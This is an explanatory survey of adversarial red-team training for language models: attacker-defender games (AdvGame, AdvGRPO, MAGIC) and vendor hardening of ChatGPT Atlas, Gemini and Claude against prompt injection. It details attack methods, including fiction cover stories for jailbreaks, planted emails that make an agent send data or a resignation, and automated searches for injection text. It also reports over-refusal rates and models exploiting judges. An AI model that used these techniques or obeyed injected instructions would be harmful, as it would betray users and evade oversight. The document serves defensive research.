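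They also retested Self-RedTeam's defenders and found smaller gains than its developers did. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts fell from 84.5% to 66.1%, a drop of about a fifth, while the developers had reported a drop of half. Before Self-RedTeam training, the model scored ten points worse in this test than in the developers' own, so the two setups must differ, but it is hard to say how much of the disagreement that explains.

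The separately trained defenders were clearly better only at the smallest size. At 3 billion parameters, 72.1% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against them, compared with 88.5% for Self-RedTeam. At 7 billion they did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam (75.6% compared with 72.6%), even though the attacker they trained against was far stronger than Self-RedTeam's. At 14 billion the gap was larger (70.6% compared with 66.1%).

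## AdvGame and AdvGRPO: separate attacker and defender models

With separate models, a developer can choose an attacker that is larger than the defender or has had its refusals removed, and can keep that attacker after training as a testing tool. AdvGame, from Meta, first appeared in December 2025, and AdvGRPO, from Microsoft, in June 2026. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-7B as a defender, but they used different algorithms, judges and training data.

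### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

AdvGame plays the same kind of round as Self-RedTeam, with harmful and harmless requests from the same collection, WildJailbreak. It mainly changes the rewards. Self-RedTeam's attacker mostly gets the negative of the defender's reward. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is a failure for the defender but no use to a malicious user.

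They therefore judge replies on compliance and deflection. A compliant reply does what the request asks, while a deflecting reply engages with the user but steers towards safe, related information. On a harmful request, the defender is rewarded when its reply deflects, and the attacker is rewarded when the defender's reply complies. On a harmless request, these rewards are swapped. The attacker now has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or a harmless request for a harmful one.

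Suppose a judge scores responses to a harmful request from 0 to 10 for compliance and for deflection. A successful jailbreak might score 9 for compliance and 0 for deflection, while gibberish might score 0 for both. An attacker rewarded with the negative of the deflection score would get 0 either way, so it would have no reason to prefer the jailbreak. Under AdvGame's rule, it gets 9 for the jailbreak and 0 for the gibberish.

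The game is no longer zero-sum, since one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. It is non-cooperative, meaning each model learns only from its own reward. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but none of the team's ablations (retraining with one component changed) uses a zero-sum reward, so it isn't clear how much dropping that reward helps.

Self-RedTeam's safety theorem relies on a zero-sum game and doesn't carry over. AdvGame does have a unique equilibrium, at which the defender's replies *y* to a prompt *x* follow

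$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the original model, *R* the defender's reward and β the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. If one reply scores a full point less than another, its relative probability then falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is a large reduction, but any unsafe reply the original model could give keeps some probability, so this equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety.

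### Preferences in place of scores

AdvGame's judge compares two replies. Paulus and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave unreliable scores to single replies but were better at choosing between two. They assume the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(R(y) - R(y')\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers *y* to *y′*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a reward 2 points higher for *y* gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every reply's reward doesn't change these probabilities.

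In each round the attacker writes two versions of the request, and a judge checks whether each is faithful to the original. The defender writes two replies to each faithful version, and the judge picks the better reply for each. The judge then compares the two attacks using those better replies, so an attack has to work against the defender's stronger attempt. A faithful attack automatically beats an unfaithful one.

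Each comparison yields a winner *y_w* and a loser *y_l*, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use without a numerical reward. The defender's loss *L* depends on how far training has changed the probability of each reply:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, and *g* measures how much more likely a reply is under π_θ than under the original model. The loss falls as the winning reply's *g* rises relative to the losing reply's. The attacker's loss has the same form, with attacks in place of replies.

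Under the published judging prompt, the judge sees both replies side by side and scores each from 0 to 10, but training uses only which reply scored higher. A bare refusal of a harmful request scores 3 to 5 and a constructive redirection scores 8 to 10, so the defender learns to redirect more than to refuse.

To test the design, the team retrained the Qwen defender with one change at a time. The first three columns show the share of test prompts that succeeded as attacks. Arena-Hard tests general usefulness by having a judge model compare answers.

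| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Judge scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| Attacker not trained to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

The "averaging" row refers to AdvGame's use of a moving average of recent weights to generate the training text. Averaging mattered more than whether the attacker learned. Without it, the model may overfit to its latest changes.

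Training the attacker helped, roughly halving the success of WildJailbreak attacks compared with using a fixed attacker. But the fixed attacker had only learned the output format, so the result shows that a trained attacker is more useful than an untrained one. It leaves open whether a good attacker has to keep learning alongside the defender.

Much of AdvGame's advantage over its GRPO version in the last row may come from the judge, because the GRPO version used one that scored replies one at a time. Compared with DPO under the same kind of judge, GRPO did better on WildJailbreak, worse on DAN and about the same on HarmBench.

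### AdvGame's results

In the Qwen experiments, the attacker and defender were separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama defender trained against an abliterated Llama because the ordinary one refused to write attacks. Training ran for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. In the tests below, GPT-4o judged whether responses contained harmful content rather than whether the defender refused.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
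|---|---|---|
| HarmBench adversarial prompts that succeed | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak adversarial prompts that succeed | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| DAN prompts that succeed | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest adversarial prompts that succeed | 38.6% → 1.2% | 29.7% → 2.1% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |

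Training also made Qwen more resistant to adaptive attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and the rate for TAP, which searches a tree of candidate prompts, fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, whose attack strings are often unreadable, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against this attack, at 23.4%. AdvGame trains only against readable attacks, and its developers make no claim about other kinds.

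Llama fared worse, refusing about 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to its weaker attacker, which they think produced too few convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful. AdvGame's Arena-Hard gains are therefore an incomplete measure of usefulness: a model can write better answers to ordinary questions and still refuse many legitimate ones. Llama also barely improved on DAN, where circuit breakers let through only 1% of attacks on the closely related Llama 3.

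### GRPO step by step

AdvGRPO trains both models with group relative policy optimisation. This method is convenient for attacks because it judges each attack against others on the same goal, so it needs no second network to predict how well an attack should do. Bullwinkel and colleagues normally sample eight single-turn attacks per goal, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for one goal, the defender answers each, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 1 by how far they achieve the goal:

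| Attack | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.5 | +1.51 |
| B | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| C | 0 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | −0.3 | −0.90 |

The advantage is again the difference from the mean (0.3) divided by the standard deviation (0.33). Because the scores are graded, the update makes B's tokens slightly more likely as well as A's. B failed more than it succeeded, but it was better than average for this goal. On an easier goal where the other attacks scored 0.9, the same 0.4 would have made B's tokens less likely.

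Two limits keep the update small. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the attacker sampled it. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where *A* is the advantage of the whole attack. Once a token from a good attack has become 20% more likely, raising it further earns nothing until the next batch. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The defender learns in the same way, except that its group consists of replies scored by how well they resist the attack.

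### Rewards with several parts

A single success score tells an attacker little when nearly every attack fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore have GPT-4.1 grade several qualities, which gives the attacker partial credit. The success score itself combines three marks out of 10:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

Here *a* measures how closely the reply matches the attacker's goal, *c* how harmful it is and *d* how detailed it is. Multiplying by *a* gives an off-topic reply a score of zero. Oddly, a fully on-topic, detailed reply with no harmful content would score 0.5, so the defender would lose half its reward for a safe answer.

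A second score measures how faithful the attacker's prompt is to the goal, how closely it follows the assigned strategy, and how fluent it is. Attackers that reason before writing also get a score for their reasoning, because safety-trained models often decided against the task while reasoning. The team added a few fixed rules after seeing how models exploited the scores. For example, the prompt score drops to zero if the attacker's formatting shows that it answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack.

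Simply adding the scores would let the one that varies most drown out the rest. Suppose the four attacks above also received prompt scores, which count half as much:

| Attack | Success score | Prompt score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.54 | +1.71 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | −0.89 | −0.69 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | −0.89 | −0.69 |

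When the scores are added first, the prompt score makes almost no difference. Group reward-decoupled policy optimisation (GDPO) normalises each score within the group before combining them, then rescales the totals across the batch (here, just these four attacks). B's poorer prompt now lowers its advantage below zero. But GDPO can also magnify a difference of a tenth of a point that may only be noise in the judge's scores.

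The defender also has two scores, resistance to attacks and helpfulness on harmless requests, but each group of replies uses only one. Separate normalisation should therefore matter mainly for the attacker, and help the defender indirectly by giving it better attacks to train against.

### Training the attacker first

AdvGRPO first trains only the attacker, against a frozen GPT-4.1. Training starts with single-message attacks and can then extend to conversations of several turns, with a separate reward for each turn. Co-training starts from the single-message attacker and an ordinary defender, and alternates between training one and the other every 10 steps. If both models start untrained, most attacks fail, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than generating strong ones, and the defender has little to learn from.

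An ablation with three runs per version shows what the components contribute to the defender. The figures are average attack success rates, with standard deviations.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Scores added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Attacker not trained first | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
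| Models alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |

The full method has the lowest average on every test, and the WildJailbreak results vary far more without separate normalisation or the attacker's head start. But with only three runs, a ten-point gap between averages could be chance when the standard deviation is 15 or more. No version collapsed, and helpfulness stayed high in all of them. The team didn't test removing the prompt score or the reasoning score, so only the design argument supports including them.

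### AdvGRPO's results

The harmful goals for training came from the AdvBench dataset, and the harmless ones came from WildJailbreak. The defender was always Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker had 7 or 14 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After, 7B attacker | After, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench adversarial prompts that succeed | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak adversarial prompts that succeed | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
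| DAN prompts that succeed | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest prompts that succeed | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer but refused more harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Each column comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

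DAN improved least, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect is because the attacks lacked variety. Their attacker came to present almost every harmful goal as research for a thriller or crime novel. Rewarding less predictable wording produced more varied settings, but they were still fictional or professional cover stories, and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second technique, which balanced the randomness of individual tokens, left the dominant strategy unchanged. The researchers conclude that the reward has to measure variety of strategy, because attacks with different wording can still use the same strategy.

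### Which differences come from the algorithm?

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare AdvGRPO with AdvGame using figures copied from the earlier AdvGame paper, instead of retesting the model. AdvGame looks safer on most of these tests, but the two teams' measurements differ even for the same Qwen2.5-7B model before adversarial training. HarmBench attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time in Meta's tests and 18.8% in Microsoft's, while WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time in Meta's and 85.9% in Microsoft's. Meta used GPT-4o to judge harm, whereas Microsoft used the classifier recommended for each benchmark, and other details of the test sets may differ too.

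Neither method made the model refuse many more harmless questions on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark. Microsoft's defender answered 95.6% of them, the same as the model before adversarial training. AdvGame's defender answered 81.2%, down from 82.4% before training in Meta's tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the gap between the two defenders as an advantage for their method. This is the most misleading comparison, because most of the gap was there before either method was applied.

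Measuring each defender against its own starting point is fairer. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker in both cases, AdvGame reduced successful attacks by 85% on HarmBench and 88% on WildJailbreak, compared with 57% and 63% for AdvGRPO. But AdvGame trained on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and it used more and newer GPUs than AdvGRPO's four A100s, so these results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

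The teams also disagree about whether GRPO is stable. Paulus and colleagues saw large fluctuations, while every version in Microsoft's ablation trained smoothly, including those without separate normalisation, the head start or long alternation, so none of those three can fully explain the stability. The teams also used different judges, learning rates and penalties, and neither varied these one at a time across both algorithms.

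### MAGIC: extending the game to conversations

MAGIC, published in February 2026, also alternates GRPO updates between separate attacker and defender models. The attacker first trains on supervised examples that cover 20 ways of rewriting a request and include reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wen and colleagues call the framework multi-turn because the attacker can adapt its next message to the defender's reply. This requires only a change to the attacker's system prompt, with no extra supervised examples of conversations.

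The gains against multi-turn attacks are modest. X-Teaming makes ten attempts at each harmful goal and counts a success if any of them works. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94.9% to 85.4%, so a persistent attacker would still usually succeed. With Self-RedTeam, it fell to 89.9%. The share of individual attempts that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

MAGIC's ablation includes a frozen attacker that can already attack, which AdvGame's ablation lacks. Training against this attacker made the defender safer than the full method did, in which the attacker keeps learning: 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8%. But the defender was also less useful. It answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5%, compared with 33.2%.

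### Separate or shared weights?

The best evidence for separate weights is how well the trained attackers perform. With ten tries per goal, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen model, more than PAIR or TAP and without any search at test time. AdvGRPO's 14-billion-parameter multi-turn attacker reached 91.0% on HarmBench against GPT-4.1, up from 60.0% before training. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three smaller models it had never trained against. A developer can reuse such an attacker on the next model, and can make it larger than the defender, which is impossible when the two share all their weights.

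Paulus and colleagues also argue, as a matter of principle, that a model that will write harmful attacks when prompted to is already unsafe as a defender. This is a fair objection to releasing a shared model that can still act as an attacker, but it doesn't show that the model is less robust against outside attackers when it acts as a defender.

Training one shared model costs less than training two, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues also argue that a single model can discover and correct its own weaknesses, while separate roles make it harder to find those peculiar to the model. Their shared model let through 2.4% of PAIR attacks, compared with 12.1% for MART, an older method that trains an attacker and its target in rounds. But the two methods differ in much more than whether the attacker and defender share weights, and Wang and colleagues' reward has no term for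 helpfulness, so extra refusals may explain part of the result. AdvGRPO's transfer results also suggest that many weaknesses are common to several models, which would make a model's knowledge of itself less valuable for finding them.

Like Paulus and colleagues, Wen and colleagues object that opposing objectives interfere when they update the same weights. The useful test is whether defenders trained with separate weights are more robust than defenders that share weights with the attacker.

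AdvGame's GRPO version allows a nearly direct comparison of separate and shared weights, because Paulus and colleagues describe it as the closest to Self-RedTeam and tested both in the same way. On Qwen, attack success on HarmBench was 16.8% with Self-RedTeam and only slightly lower, 14.9%, with AdvGame's GRPO version. On WildJailbreak, the difference was larger, 41.1% against 22.3%. The two methods also differ in other ways, including the attacker reward, so even the larger gain may not come from separate weights.

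*The Attacker in the Mirror* still has the cleanest comparison, because it gave the attacker and defender separate adapters on the same frozen model. The separate attackers were stronger, but the resulting defenders were clearly better only at 3 billion parameters, so the benefit of separation to the defender remains unproven.

Adapters also weaken the argument that separate attacker and defender models need too much memory, since both roles can use a single copy of the large frozen model. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of Self-RedTeam's developers, extended this arrangement to models with up to 35 billion parameters and to attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. Both attackers and defenders improved, including on goals absent from training.

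## Training assistants and browser agents to ignore injected instructions, 2025 to 2026

The attacker-defender games described so far rely on a judge model to decide whether a reply is harmful. Attacks that use injected instructions can often be checked more reliably, because a program can detect whether an assistant revealed a PIN or sent an email. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) trained commercial models to ignore such instructions and kept looking for new attacks to train on.

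### Conflicts that a program can grade

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks that OpenAI built to teach models the instruction hierarchy. The tasks are designed to avoid three problems. First, a model may break a developer's rule because the task is too hard for it, rather than because it followed the wrong instruction. Second, a judge model may misread a subtle conflict between instructions, and the model being trained can learn to exploit such mistakes. Third, the model being trained can learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

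Their hierarchy has four levels: system messages from the model's provider, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages, and tool outputs. Working down from the top, each level narrows the set of acceptable replies:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies that the higher levels allow, and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies level *i*. If no reply is in both sets, the model ignores the instruction at level *i*. For example, if the system message requires JSON, a user who asks for French gets JSON in French, but a user who asks for plain text still gets JSON.

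Taken literally, this rule doesn't stop every injection. In the worked example at the start, an email included an instruction to make a remark about penguins. That doesn't conflict with the user's request for a summary, so the rule would allow it. Wallace and colleagues (2024) had avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. The newer rule blocks such requests only if a higher-level instruction explicitly excludes them or a sensible reading of what the user wants does.

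Each task consists of a high-priority message, an empty slot for a lower-priority one, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The high-priority message might ban certain words or give the model a PIN to keep secret. Harder tasks combine two to six such rules, or ask for an answer about the lower-priority message in a strict format. The attacker can write only in the slot, so the grader can be written in advance. A language model drafts the tasks and graders, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The team discards any task whose grader misgrades the samples, and reviews the rest by hand.

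One of their examples shows why they avoided judge models. A system message told the defender to label messages "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and the attacker asked for a capital first letter. The defender correctly kept to lower case, but a judge model scored the exchange as a win for the attacker. Training on that score would have penalised the defender for following the hierarchy.

The tasks must also stay easy under attack. Otherwise the attacker could turn a simple counting task into one with thousands of words, and win because the defender counts badly. These requirements exclude jailbreaks, because a program can't judge their success objectively, so the method depends on the defender generalising from simple rules to harder cases. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses programs to write the training answers. It runs code for each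 of two text-processing instructions to produce a pair of replies for preference training.

### Attacks written during training

A frozen model without safety guardrails writes an attack message for the slot, tests it on the current defender, receives the grader's pass-or-fail result, and revises the message. When it stops or runs out of attempts, its last version becomes the training prompt. The defender then answers this prompt several times, the program grades each answer, and RL updates the defender. Guo and colleagues mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

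The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist as training goes on because it has to find ones that work on the current defender. The fixed attacker in AdvGame's ablation had no comparable way to search. A developer may therefore get some of the benefit of a learning attacker without training one, though this requires many extra queries to the defender.

A quarter of the task types discourage blanket refusals by having the attacker make harmless requests look forbidden, as in Self-RedTeam. One such request is for a dummy PIN when the system message protects a real one. The attacker is also told that a second, unguarded model should still answer the rewritten request correctly, which discourages rewrites that no model could answer.

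OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller commercial model, on these tasks. Every row of the table except the last gives the share of prompts it handled correctly.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
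| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden, from IH-Challenge | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests based on TensorTrust, a public attack game | 91% | 90% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The model generalised beyond tasks that a program can grade. For example, when it had a written safety policy in its system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Results on prompt injection were less even, as the perfect score came on a fixed set of attacks and the public test improved by only three points. Chat quality also fell slightly, and a separate score for users' preferences dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

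When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Helpfulness on safety-related conversations also fell, from 77.3% to 61.3%.

They also paid 127 people to attack the models on these tasks, with a bounty for each success, and let them refine their attacks as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The rate fell to 7.1% when the team added a monitor, which used the same model to check each reply.

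An automated attacker made steadier progress. The team removed a GPT-5 model's refusals, then trained it with RL to attack a frozen copy of the hardened GPT-5-Mini. Its success rate started low and climbed throughout training, though more slowly when the monitor was in place. One round of hardening therefore didn't protect the model from an attacker that kept learning.

### The Atlas loop

A browser agent is harder to protect than a chatbot because any page it opens may contain an injection and it can act through the user's accounts. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on this agent and retrains it.

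OpenAI trains the attacker with RL. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again several times. The full record helps because harmful browser tasks can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and a failure signal alone wouldn't show whether the agent ignored the injection at once or nearly completed the attacker's task. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outside users, so its own attacker has information real attackers lack.

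In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work. When it published the post in December 2025, it had already released one retrained checkpoint to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent, and it can add techniques seen in real attacks to the process.

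OpenAI published no success rate from before or after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The closest published figure is the rise from 44% to 100% on the internal test in IH-Challenge, which includes attacks like the one in the Atlas demonstration. However, that result is for a different model, and the attacks did not adapt to it. OpenAI continued with this approach, and Wallace and colleagues report that it used a series of stronger attackers, the precursors of GPT-Red, in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

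### Gemini against adaptive attacks

Google had published before-and-after figures for its own model seven months earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks meant to steal private data. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker has planted text in it to make Gemini send out a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

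The attacker knows neither the private detail nor the rest of the conversation, so it needs a single text that works in as many conversations as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[\,\text{Success}\big(M(u,d,a),\, d\big)\,\big]$$

Here *u* is the user's side of the conversation, *d* the private detail, *a* the planted text and *M* the model. Success is 1 if *M* calls the function that sends *d* to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. A program can check this, much as in IH-Challenge.

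Google used three automated methods to search for the best text. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely the target is to make the harmful call. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this likelihood. The third method is a version of TAP, the tree search used to test AdvGame. Since an attack either works or doesn't, this version measures progress by how closely the target's output resembles the desired function call. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

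Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks, a process it calls "model hardening". The researchers generated thousands more attacks from the successful ones and placed them in varied conversations. To get good answers for supervised fine-tuning, they ran the model with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information, then kept the replies that resisted the attack and did what the user had asked. Fine-tuning on these replies teaches the model to behave as though the warning were there. The training also included RL.

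The researchers reran the three searches, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best text from each search obtained the passport number in conversations held back for testing. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
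| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate across the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. That is a drop of 47 percentage points, or a little over half, though Shi and colleagues call it a reduction of about 47%. Most of the improvement was against Beam Search's random tokens. Attacks in ordinary language still often worked, and the hardened model had almost no protection against TAP on the unfamiliar calendar tool.

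The table compares two generations of Gemini, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They suggest that this partly explains the smaller gains against attacks written in ordinary language. If so, the training may have helped more than the table shows.

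Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust on a fixed test than on the adaptive ones. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. The prompts used five tools absent from the training data, so familiarity with the tools cannot fully explain the drop. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive tests.

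The warning that helped produce the training answers also worked well as a defence on its own. In the calendar test, it cut TAP's success rate against the older Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Against Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time with the warning and 94.6% without it. In this test, the warning therefore provided most of the protection and the training added a little. But a blanket warning can also stop the model from sharing private data when the user wants it to, which limits its use in a real product.

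Shi and colleagues conclude that training can't make a model immune, because no one can list every possible attack. Google protects Gemini with other defences, including using classifiers to look for injections, removing suspicious links, and asking the user for confirmation.

### Claude and its growing library of attacks

Anthropic also trains Claude with RL on simulated web pages that contain injections. It says it rewards Claude for recognising malicious instructions and refusing to comply with them, but it doesn't say whether the reward also depends on finishing the user's task. In the penguin example, that condition stopped the agent from earning a reward by refusing.

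In November 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without extra safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% against each of two earlier models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. New safeguards reduced these rates to between 1.4% and 2.0%. The tests compared finished models, so they don't measure how much of Opus 4.5's lead came from training against injections.

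Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, whereas OpenAI says that its trained attacker found strategies its human testers had missed. Both could be true, since the companies used different attackers, and humans and machines can each find attacks that the other misses.

By 2026 Anthropic was collecting successful attacks in a library to train later models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the attacks came from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic retired its original evaluation because none of the attacks in it succeeded against the newer models Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, even without extra safeguards.

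Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without safeguards, these succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.8% of the cases where they reached the model, and against Opus 4.5 in 17.6%. This is strong evidence that newer Claude models resist injections better, but it doesn't measure how much adversarial training contributed. It also shows that a score of zero means little once developers have trained against similar attacks. Anthropic reports that with its current safeguards, which screen web content and check each action against the user's request, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and the success rate against Fable 5 was 0.3%.

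### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Google's 94.6% and Anthropic's 8.0% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Claude is twelve times safer. Google's figure is for the best text it found after thousands of queries to the model, while Anthropic's is an average over all the attacks that reached Claude. The attackers, the tasks and the private data at stake also differ.

Even a single model can have very different scores. These are published results for Claude Opus 4.5:

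| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 browser test, no extra safeguards | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's 2025 browser test, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's newer test, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Anthropic's newer test, best safeguards from November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Gray Swan's test, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's test, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan's test, 100 attempts | 63% |

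The safeguards that blocked most of the otherwise successful attacks in the 2025 test made almost no difference against the stronger attacks in the newer test. The last three rows come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They show that the success of an attack depends heavily on the number of attempts.

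There is no simple way to convert between attempt budgets. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A developer would need to know how the successes are spread across scenarios to predict the rate for a different number of attempts.

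The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

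The companies also publish different kinds of results. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings, some of them tested with several limits on the number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks that arrive through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, keeps the larger Gemini 4 Carbon's protection against prompt injection, but Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* gives no figure for either model.

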